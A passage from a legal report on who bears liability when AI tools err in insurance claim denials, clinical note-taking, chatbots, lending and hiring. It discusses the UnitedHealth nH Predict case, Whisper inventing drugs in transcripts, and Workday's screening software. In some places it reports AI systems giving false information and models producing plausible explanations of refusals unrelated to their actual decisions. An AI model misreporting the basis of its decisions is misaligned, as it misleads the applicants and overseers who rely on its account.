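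As a result, the accuracy of nH Predict is hardly at issue. The outcome could depend on whether UnitedHealth's physicians really made the decisions, regardless of how good the model is. An insurer could reduce its exposure to this kind of claim by rewriting its documents to disclose the software.

Federal law continues to narrow cases of this kind. In July 2026 a federal appeals court in California upheld the dismissal of a separate lawsuit over how UnitedHealth markets its Medicare Advantage plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). That ruling does not bind the court in Minnesota.

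### The supplier and the latest rulings

The tool's supplier, naviHealth, began reviewing care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. It also serves other insurers and supplies people as well as software, with about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 physicians in early 2026.

naviHealth is a defendant too, but the case will probably reveal little about how an insurer and an independent supplier would divide a loss. The companies share lawyers and filed a single answer. One of their defences is that unnamed third parties caused or contributed to the harm, but neither company blames the other. If naviHealth were independent, it could argue that it had promised the patients nothing, and UnitedHealth would have to seek recourse under the contract between them.

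The same court's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board and any projections of how much buying naviHealth would save on this type of care. It does not have to produce the source code, data or rules behind the tool, because the magistrate judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim.

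The judge cited a 2024 Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This suggests the software may have contributed, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase alone doesn't show which was responsible.

In the latest ruling, the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the judge let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, without deciding whether the defence is correct. Under this doctrine, courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth is using it against the plaintiffs' theory that they overpaid for their insurance. The plaintiffs had objected, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*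 (2026), that UnitedHealth had missed the deadline by more than a year.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise or whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the class motion and required the parties to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September, however, the judge asked them to propose new dates.

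### What carries over to foundation models

The contract claim would work the same way against an insurer that used a foundation model, because a promise that clinicians will decide applies regardless of what kind of software replaces them. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, also emphasise whether the insurer kept its contractual promises.

UnitedHealth has to produce the design documents because its own corporate group controls the tool. If nH Predict had run on OpenAI's model, the evidence would be harder to get, because many of the most useful records would belong to a company outside the lawsuit. The plaintiffs could subpoena those records, but courts tend to protect outsiders from broad demands.

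Foundation models also have to be tested differently from nH Predict. An insurer can compare nH Predict's estimate of a patient's stay with the actual stay, although a denial can end the stay early and make a low estimate look correct. A foundation model that summarises a patient's records produces no single number to check. It might omit the one note that justified another week of care, and a physician who read only the summary would then deny the claim in good faith.

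### Laws that require a clinician to deny care

Some states set the role of clinicians by law. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The duty applies even if the insurer works through an outside company that uses the software.

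Such a law can still permit a very quick review. Arizona's version, in force since July 2026, addresses this more directly by requiring the insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It would still be hard to prove that a physician merely approved the software's answer without records of what the physician read and for how long.

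These laws would not have helped the Lokken plaintiffs much, because the Medicare Act would probably override them too. Medicare itself requires a physician or other appropriate professional to review denials based on medical necessity. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare also told insurers that they could not end a patient's care after a hospital stay solely because an algorithm had predicted that the patient would need less time in care. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

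Requiring a clinician to make the decision protects patients from some of a model's errors, but it also gives the model's provider a better defence, because the law has made someone else responsible.

Texas extends regulation somewhat further up the supply chain. A 2025 law prohibits "utilization review agents", including outside companies that review care for insurers, from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care. It also lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect how they use such systems. A company doing naviHealth's work could therefore answer to the regulator directly, though a provider that only supplied the underlying model probably would not.

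## Hospitals, clinicians and the makers of medical AI

In hospitals too, a clinician usually reads an AI tool's output before acting on it. If the output is wrong and a patient is hurt, the patient can sue the clinician and the hospital under well-established rules, but claims against the tool's makers are much less certain.

The best-documented medical chain begins with Whisper, an OpenAI model that turns speech into text.

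### From Whisper to the patient's record

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 and let anyone download it. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, used it to build a product that transcribes appointments and drafts the clinician's notes. The Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the product, including the Mankato Clinic in Minnesota and Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Nabla estimated that the product had transcribed 7 million visits.

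OpenAI had advised against relying on Whisper for important decisions. Hugging Face's *Whisper*, a documentation page that repeats parts of OpenAI's documentation, recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and warns that transcripts may include words nobody spoke. It suggests this happens because Whisper predicts the next likely word as it transcribes, so it can continue with plausible text after the speaker stops.

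*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened, using 13,140 short recordings of 437 people retelling fairy tales, describing pictures or talking about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023, looked for passages that changed between runs, and checked those by hand against what the speaker had said.

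Whisper invented text when transcribing 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Silence seems to explain part of the difference, since recordings of speakers with aphasia contained no speech for about 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the others. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up facts such as names or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster.

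The recordings averaged ten seconds, so a fifteen-minute appointment is about as long as ninety of them. At the same rate, Whisper would have added made-up text about once per appointment. This estimate is rough, because people talk differently to a doctor than to a researcher asking about Cinderella. The method also missed any made-up text that came out the same way twice, so the true rate was probably higher.

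These figures describe Whisper as it was in early 2023. When the researchers retested the 187 recordings that December, only 12 still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on the same recordings, but the researchers had chosen those recordings because Whisper had failed on them, which biased the comparison against Whisper.

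The Associated Press article reports more alarming figures. One developer found invented text in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts, but the article doesn't explain how the developer counted, so that figure deserves less weight than the study's findings. Schellmann co-wrote both the article and the study. The article also reports that Whisper made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics", which shows the medical risk.

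### Nabla's reply

Two days after the article, Nabla (2024) replied that its customers were not using ordinary Whisper. The company had spent three years and $5 million on its own version, which it trained on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Its software also splits each draft note into individual facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and the information it has about the patient. The clinician then reviews the note while they still remember the visit clearly.

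If the speech model puts a drug in the transcript that nobody mentioned, a note that lists the drug will still match the transcript. The automatic check would catch the mistake only if other information about the patient contradicted it.

Nabla (2024) then ran its model on the 187 recordings from the study, and its reviewers found no invented text, an improvement on the 12 failures that remained in Whisper itself. But with only 187 recordings, the true failure rate on similar audio could still be as high as about 1.6%, and none of the recordings came from a medical appointment.

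Nabla also erased the audio by default, arguing that storing every appointment would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could keep a recording if their employer and the patient agreed. Patients have good reason to want their recordings deleted, but William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". A patient who sues may also have no way to prove what was said in the room. UI Health Care, a hospital system in Iowa, promises patients in *What is Nabla?* that the provider reviews each note and that Nabla does not keep the recording.

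### Whisper since 2024

Whisper still writes sentences for audio that contains no speech, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), which tested several versions on 1,810 such clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of inputs without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same model on their own test set. They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with only a slight loss of accuracy on real speech.

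The gap between 40% and 87% suggests how much the result depends on the choice of clips. Neither figure is an error rate for medical visits, in which people speak most of the time. These tests also measure errors in transcripts, but the hospital keeps the finished note. The software that writes the note can remove transcript errors or add new ones.

The fault can also spread to other models. OpenAI trained large-v3 partly on 4 million hours of audio that large-v2 had transcribed, and other developers have trained smaller models on Whisper's output. A hospital could therefore buy a product that does not contain Whisper but makes some of the same errors, and have no contract that mentions OpenAI.

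Open publication has an advantage over API access because users can retrain the model themselves. Nabla could do this with Whisper, whereas an insurer affected by the image bug in GPT-6 Sol could only wait for OpenAI to fix it. This helps the hospital, but it also gives OpenAI a defence, because Nabla had the warning and the means to repair the model.

### Who would answer for an invented drug

In an invented example, a patient pauses to remember her medicines. The transcript fills the pause with the name of a blood thinner she has never taken, and her doctor approves the note. A month later she has a stroke. The emergency team reads that she takes a blood thinner, so it withholds a clot-dissolving drug that would be dangerous to combine with one, and she is left disabled. The hospital, which pays Nabla $240,000 a year, settles with her for $6 million.

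The doctor who approved the note is the easiest person to sue. In a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. The doctor was in the room and signed a note listing a drug nobody had mentioned, so arguing that the software was usually right would not help much.

The emergency team has a better defence, because clinicians have to rely on the record when a patient cannot speak. The patient would have to show that a careful team would have checked with her family or pharmacy in the time available.

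The hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be liable for its own, for example if it buys the tool without testing it or schedules so many appointments that doctors cannot read their notes. This second kind of claim matters where the doctors are independent contractors, because a hospital is often not automatically liable for their negligence. Deleting the audio could also count against the hospital if it could have kept recordings for a short time and chose not to.

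Nabla's liability depends partly on its contract. Under the *Master Subscription Agreement* (undated, so the terms may have differed in 2024), Nabla does not promise that its output is accurate, and the customer is "solely responsible" for reviewing it. Nabla does warrant that the service will substantially match its documentation. If it does not, the customer can get a correction or, failing that, end the contract and recover unused prepaid fees.

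The hospital would probably recover nothing under this agreement, because Nabla excludes liability "for any claim by any other party" and the $6 million went to settle such a claim. Even without that exclusion, the usual cap of twelve months' fees would limit recovery to $240,000, or 4% of the settlement.

If the patient sued Nabla instead, the hospital might have to pay for Nabla's defence. The customer indemnifies Nabla against claims related to "Customer Data", which includes data that clinicians generate by using the service. An AI-written note seems to fit that definition. The liability cap does not apply to this indemnity. Disputes under the agreement go to the courts of New York, so other hospitals could learn the outcomes.

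OpenAI is the furthest from the patient and the hardest to hold liable. The version of Whisper on Hugging Face carries the open Apache 2.0 licence, which offers no warranty and disclaims nearly all liability. A cap based on fees would be meaningless, because a company that downloads the model pays nothing. The patient never accepted the licence, so they could still sue OpenAI for negligence. OpenAI would reply that it had warned against such uses and that Nabla had since retrained the model. Without the audio, the patient might not be able to show whether the error came from Whisper, from Nabla's changes or from the software that wrote the note.

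Other vendors of AI notes use similar terms. Altera's *Paragon Ambient Listening Specific Terms* (2025) makes the client solely responsible for finding and correcting errors. PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA* (2026) bars customers from disclosing performance test results to anyone else, so a hospital that found in testing that the tool had invented a drug might not be free to warn other hospitals. Nabla prohibits customers from using the service to monitor its performance. That wording is probably aimed at competitors, but a hospital that has a duty to monitor its tools should have it changed.

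### What courts have done with faulty software

To see how such a case might end, Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, inside and outside health care. Very few concerned AI. Many injury claims also settle without a written decision, so the sample is better evidence of the arguments courts accept than of how often patients win.

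Some of the cases involved software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. This case is the closest to the invented drug, because the software gave a false impression of the patient's treatment. Other cases involved software inside devices, such as an infusion pump that delivered a fatal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it wrongly.

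In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave physicians the final decision.

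In *Sampson*, a contract the patient never saw helped defeat his family's claim, which a liability cap could not normally do. Nabla's agreement similarly leaves all clinical decisions to the customer's care team. Other courts have let negligence claims against developers proceed, so the result depends heavily on the state.

Patients who sue software makers often fail because they cannot identify the defect. They have to show how and why the software went wrong, and most states also expect them to describe a reasonable, safer design. An expert can do this for a confusing screen, but for a model with more than a billion weights, the expert might have to show that a different training method would have prevented the error. Aparin and colleagues demonstrated a change that reduces the fault in Whisper, which could help patients who sue over that model.

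In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello concluded from this that a poor model nobody can explain may lead to fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers find it harder to prove that the poor model caused the harm.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to agree in the contract how losses will be divided. A developer could pay for errors in its model's output, and the hospital for misuse and poor deployment. They also recommend requiring the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance. Developers have tended to ask instead for disclaimers and hold-harmless clauses, in which the hospital agrees not to sue the developer or agrees to cover its losses. Mello and Guha thought hospitals could resist because so many developers wanted their business and data.

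Nabla's, Altera's and PointClickCare's terms suggest that a hospital has to ask. The proposed division would also need a rule for mixed cases. In the Nabla example, the model added the blood thinner and the doctor approved it, so each side could say that the other should pay. A fixed split, such as half each, might save both a long argument over a recording that no longer exists.

### Warnings, products and the FDA

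Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices often rely on the learned intermediary rule. A maker that adequately warns the physician has generally met its duty to warn the patient, because the physician understands the product and can decide what the patient needs to know. Courts have not settled whether the rule covers software that is not a medical device. The rule is also a defense only to claims about warnings, so a patient could still argue that the design was defective.

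A general warning to check the notes might not be adequate. A vendor that knows its model invents text during silences could tell doctors to take particular care with patients who speak slowly. Nabla's reminders to review and edit would be a stronger defence if they included this advice. OpenAI's warning is in documentation for developers, which the doctor probably never read. A federal bill would go further than this rule and shield some developers whose users are professionals.

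Mello and Guha found that courts were reluctant to apply strict product liability to software because it is not tangible. Two years later, HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reported that there was still no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

Federal law blocks some claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the riskiest devices in detail before approving them, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to demand more of a device approved this way. Patients can still claim that the maker broke a federal requirement. Most AI devices have only clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Patients can usually sue over cleared devices.

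Much hospital software needs neither. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options.
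4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these criteria in a new version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that recommended a single option used to fail the third criterion. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define that phrase. Supporting time-critical decisions is also no longer a reason to fail the third criterion, according to the National Law Review.

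The tool's status affects a claim against its maker as follows:

| Status of the tool | FDA review before sale | Effect on a patient's claim against the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Device with premarket approval | Detailed review of safety and effectiveness | Federal law blocks most state claims |
| Device with clearance | Comparison with an existing device | Most state claims can proceed |
| Single-recommendation tool the FDA chooses not to regulate | None | No approval to block the claim, and the patient can argue that the tool is legally an unreviewed device |
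| Software that meets all four criteria | None | No approval to block the claim, but the maker can argue that the clinician was able to check the recommendation |

A company whose tool stays outside FDA review therefore cannot use an approval to block a lawsuit, but it has a stronger argument for blaming the clinician. To stay outside review, it has to design the tool so that a clinician can judge the recommendation independently, and it can then argue that the clinician should have done so.

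Small details can determine whether software is regulated as a device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* describes software that predicts a patient's future heart risk from weight, blood pressure and other established data. This software can avoid device regulation, but not if the maker adds unvalidated inputs or uses it to predict an imminent event.

By that test, a tool that warns nurses of sepsis would probably still be a device. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes hypothetical software that scans 60 factors in a patient's record every fifteen minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts at least a 25% risk. A nurse with several patients could hardly review 60 factors before responding, so the tool might fail the fourth criterion as well.

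A product that only writes notes usually falls outside device regulation because it does not recommend a diagnosis or treatment. Nabla would therefore have no regulatory approval to cite in its defense if the patient with the invented blood thinner sued, and no regulator would have tested its model before the hospital bought it. If the product began suggesting diagnoses, the four criteria would apply to that function.

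### How jurors judge a doctor who used AI

Most of these doctrines leave the final judgment about the doctor to a jury. A team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University tested how AI affects that judgment in an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one who missed a brain bleed and one who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether an AI tool had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. For the brain bleed, the results were:

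| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every scenario. Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly if an AI tool had caught it. If the tool had missed it too, they were only slightly more lenient, though the effect grew once they learned how often such tools miss things. A hospital's lawyer would therefore want the vendor's error rates, which is another reason for the hospital to require them in the contract.

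How a hospital uses the tool also matters. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the same group compared radiologists who reviewed a scan once with those who reviewed it twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* announced the study in March 2026, and Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors blamed the radiologist after a single review and 53% after two. A second review takes time, though, and hospitals often buy the tool to save time.

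In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose an AI tool recommended. The 1,202 American participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended a standard dose, accepting it scored 5.45 and rejecting it scored 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the two decisions scored about the same. The study's 248 German physicians also thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it.

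Written scenarios are a weak substitute for a trial, in which jurors hear experts and discuss the case for days. The participants also judged only the doctor and were not asked to assign any blame to the company that made the tool. But the results suggest that a doctor who disagrees with the AI takes a legal risk, even though vendors' contracts depend on doctors being willing to do so. If doctors respond by deferring to the tool, their review protects patients less, but the contracts still assume a full review.

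### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, bars hospitals from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patient care. This is another duty that they cannot pass to a vendor. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the regulation in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination. It applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding, which includes nearly every American hospital.

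Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure one of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The department said it could consider a hospital's size, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer had told the hospital when judging whether its efforts were reasonable. A hospital could say in its defence that it received no information from the developer, but a large hospital would still have to explain why it had not asked for any.

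Whisper shows how a tool can fall outside the duty to investigate. It performs worse for people with aphasia, which can be a disability, but it has no input that measures disability, only audio with more silence in it. A hospital that checked its tools for inputs such as age and race would miss the problem. The general ban on discrimination could still apply if a note-taking product counts as supporting decisions about care. The invented blood thinner did affect such a decision.

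Enforcement against this kind of harm has become less likely. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent. Using a tool that makes more errors for some patients than others would usually be such a practice.

### Rules that make developers disclose

To meet these duties, a hospital needs to know how its tools were made. In December 2023, the federal office that certifies health record software issued a rule requiring developers to disclose this. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with its certified software has had to give users 31 kinds of information about the tool, including its intended use, its training data, its known limitations, and how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness. The developer must also publish a summary of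 how it manages the tool's risks.

This covers companies such as Epic for the predictive tools they supply themselves. It does not directly bind a separate vendor whose product a hospital connects to its records, or the provider of the underlying model. If Epic supplies a tool that runs on OpenAI's model, Epic has to describe the training data but can only pass on what OpenAI has told it.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these AI disclosures as part of a broad deregulation of health software. A hospital's technical staff and lawyers could use the disclosures, and so could an expert trying to identify a defect for an injured patient, even if the documents were long and few clinicians read them, as critics of the original rule had argued. Without the requirement, hospitals would have to bargain for the same information. Large hospital systems, which needed the rule least,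 would find this easiest.

### The settlement with Pieces Technologies

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, has acted directly against a vendor. In September 2024 he announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

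To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The result would depend on what the company counted as severe.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years it must explain how it defines and calculates any such figures it advertises, and tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Nobody received compensation under the settlement, and Paxton did not allege that any patient had been hurt.

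Paxton could act against Pieces without proving an injury or a design defect because he relied on Texas's law against deceptive trade practices, which applies to what a company tells its customers. An attorney general could use such a law to challenge Nabla's statement that its model was "immune" to the problems in the Whisper study, though Nabla did explain how it had checked. A vendor that publishes no accuracy figures is much harder to accuse of deception, so this kind of enforcement could encourage vendors to tell hospitals less.

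## Lawsuits that test whether a supplier can be held liable

People harmed by an AI system usually bring claims against the company they dealt with, and blaming the software rarely succeeds as a defence. A few plaintiffs have sued the supplier instead. Some of their claims have survived a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the court assesses the allegations but not the evidence.

### Air Canada's chatbot

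When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price flights to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but got no refund.

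In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The tribunal accepted all of this and awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees.

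The decision does not bind other courts, and neither side argued the case very thoroughly. Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada sent an employee who relied on contract terms without producing them. A bank that produced clear terms might do better. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot answered Moffatt about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably much simpler than a current model. But the tribunal's reasoning would cover a current model too, because the tribunal treated information from a chatbot the same as information from an ordinary web page.

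The decision names no supplier, and pursuing one for C$812 would not have been worthwhile. If a bank's chatbot gave 50,000 customers an answer that cost each of them as much as Moffatt lost, the bank would owe about C$32.5 million before interest and fees. Its contract with the supplier would then matter much more.

### A lender's duty to explain a refusal

American lenders must also give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the detailed rules, says in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence. Telling applicants that they missed a qualifying score, or ticking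 the closest reason on a form, is not enough. Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* points out that the duty stays with the lender even if a third party supplied the model.

A lender that uses a foundation model can easily appear to meet this duty without meeting it. If the lender prompts the model to explain a refusal, the model will generate a fluent reason, such as a short employment history, that may have had little to do with the decision. The CFPB expects lenders to validate explanations they generate after the decision.

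The lender with the $60 million loss could lengthen the employment history in the file and see whether the model still refused. With 1,000 applications a month and a 23% refusal rate, testing five possible reasons ten times each for each refusal would take 11,500 runs a month. The lender could afford that, but it would learn only which changes affect the model's answer, and would have to turn them into a reason it could defend.

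Massachusetts enforced this duty against Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, in a 2025 settlement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest's staff chose reasons for refusals from a drop-down menu that omitted some factors the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, and that they picked another reason if the real one was missing. Sometimes the software that generated reasons failed, and an employee allegedly had to work out why a model had refused someone without being able to see how it had reached that result. Earnest denied all the allegations (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*).

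The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Until September 2017, one model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's school, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

The state named no outside supplier, and the model that used default rates as a factor was a scorecard whose variables people had chosen. But a lender using someone else's foundation model would find it very hard to meet the terms Earnest accepted. Earnest must keep an inventory of each underwriting model's algorithms, training data and parameters. It must also have methods to ensure it uses interpretable models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose most of that information, so a lender that agreed to the same terms might have to stop using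 their models for credit decisions.

Lending cases based on disparate impact have since become harder to bring under federal law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules from 21 July 2026, though courts may not accept its reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the change. None of the main amendments Greenberg Traurig lists affects lenders' duty to explain why they refused credit.

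### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the case as the first proposed class action to target AI screening software so broadly.

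*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is an employment case, but it is relevant to lenders and insurers because the judge had to decide when a software supplier shares its customer's legal duties. Federal employment laws prohibit discrimination by an employer and by "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin held that the plaintiff, Mobley, had adequately alleged that Workday was such an agent. She rejected his theory that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate.

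She reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated part of their traditional role, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's software. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her finding that the software was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" instead of applying the employers' own criteria "in a rote way". By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants would not be an agent.

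Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the theory using the common law of agency, which requires four things:

1. The customer agrees that the supplier will act for it.
2. The supplier acts on the customer's behalf.
3. The customer has a right to control the supplier.
4. The supplier agrees to act or performs the service.

The control requirement is difficult to meet because an employer cannot inspect Workday's model or supervise it while it runs. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. The employer can turn features off, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract. An employer similarly controls a recruitment firm without telling it how to judge each candidate.

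Chang then draws the line between an agent and the maker of a tool according to how much of the decision the customer has handed over. Applied to finance and health care, the test might work like this:

| What the supplier provides | Agent under Chang's test? | Comparable example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage without scoring or filtering | No | A bank's archive of loan files |
| A published model that the customer runs itself | No | Whisper, which Nabla downloaded |
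| Recommendations that staff really assess | No | FIS's agent, if investigators often disagree with it |
| Recommendations that staff almost never override | Yes | The same agent, if investigators approve nearly everything |
| Automatic rejections | Yes | A lending product that refuses applicants by itself |

A supplier's status could therefore depend on how its customer's staff behave. FIS might become an agent of one bank but remain a toolmaker for another that uses the same software. This makes the supplier's legal risk hard to predict, but also gives it a reason to find out whether its customers' staff read its recommendations.

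### Whether a model provider could be an agent

A general-purpose provider fits the theory less well than Workday does. Workday built its tools for hiring and sold them to employers, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic receives a loan file with instructions that the lender or an integrator wrote. The provider would say it never agreed to assess borrowers, and could point to usage policies that forbid automated credit decisions without human review.

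Chang uses *Walters v. OpenAI* to mark the limit of supplier liability. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, got false information and recognised the error within about an hour and a half. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the resulting defamation case. In Chang's reading, the user still made the decisions, since the journalist chose the question and judged the answer.

The argument is weaker if the lender leaves the judgment to the model. If the lender tells the model only to read the file and decide whether the applicant is likely to repay, the model determines which facts matter, so it is hardly applying the lender's criteria "in a rote way". Judge Lin's reasoning about delegation would fit this use fairly well, although the provider could still object that it had not agreed to the role.

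An integrator is easier to hold liable than the model provider behind it. If FIS sells an AI agent designed for credit decisions, it can hardly claim that it didn't expect banks to use the product that way. California's October 2025 employment regulations could extend liability to the model provider, because they define an employer's agent as anyone who acts for the employer "directly or indirectly", including through an automated system. But a provider behind an integrator acts indirectly at most, and it would probably deny acting for the employer at all.

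Lending law might let an applicant sue a supplier without relying on agency law, because the CFPB's rules define a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions. But a company that takes part in a decision is generally not liable for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice beforehand. A model provider that has never seen a lender's results would use this as its defense. The defense would weaken once the lender sent it evidence that the model was refusing the wrong people.

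In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, job applicants sued under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for employers, lenders and insurers. According to Chang, it is harder to call Eightfold an agent because its software only makes recommendations to recruiters. The Act might apply to an integrator that gathers data on applicants and sells scores, but it is less likely to apply to the developer of a foundation model if the model only reads the file the lender sends.

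### What Mobley still has to prove

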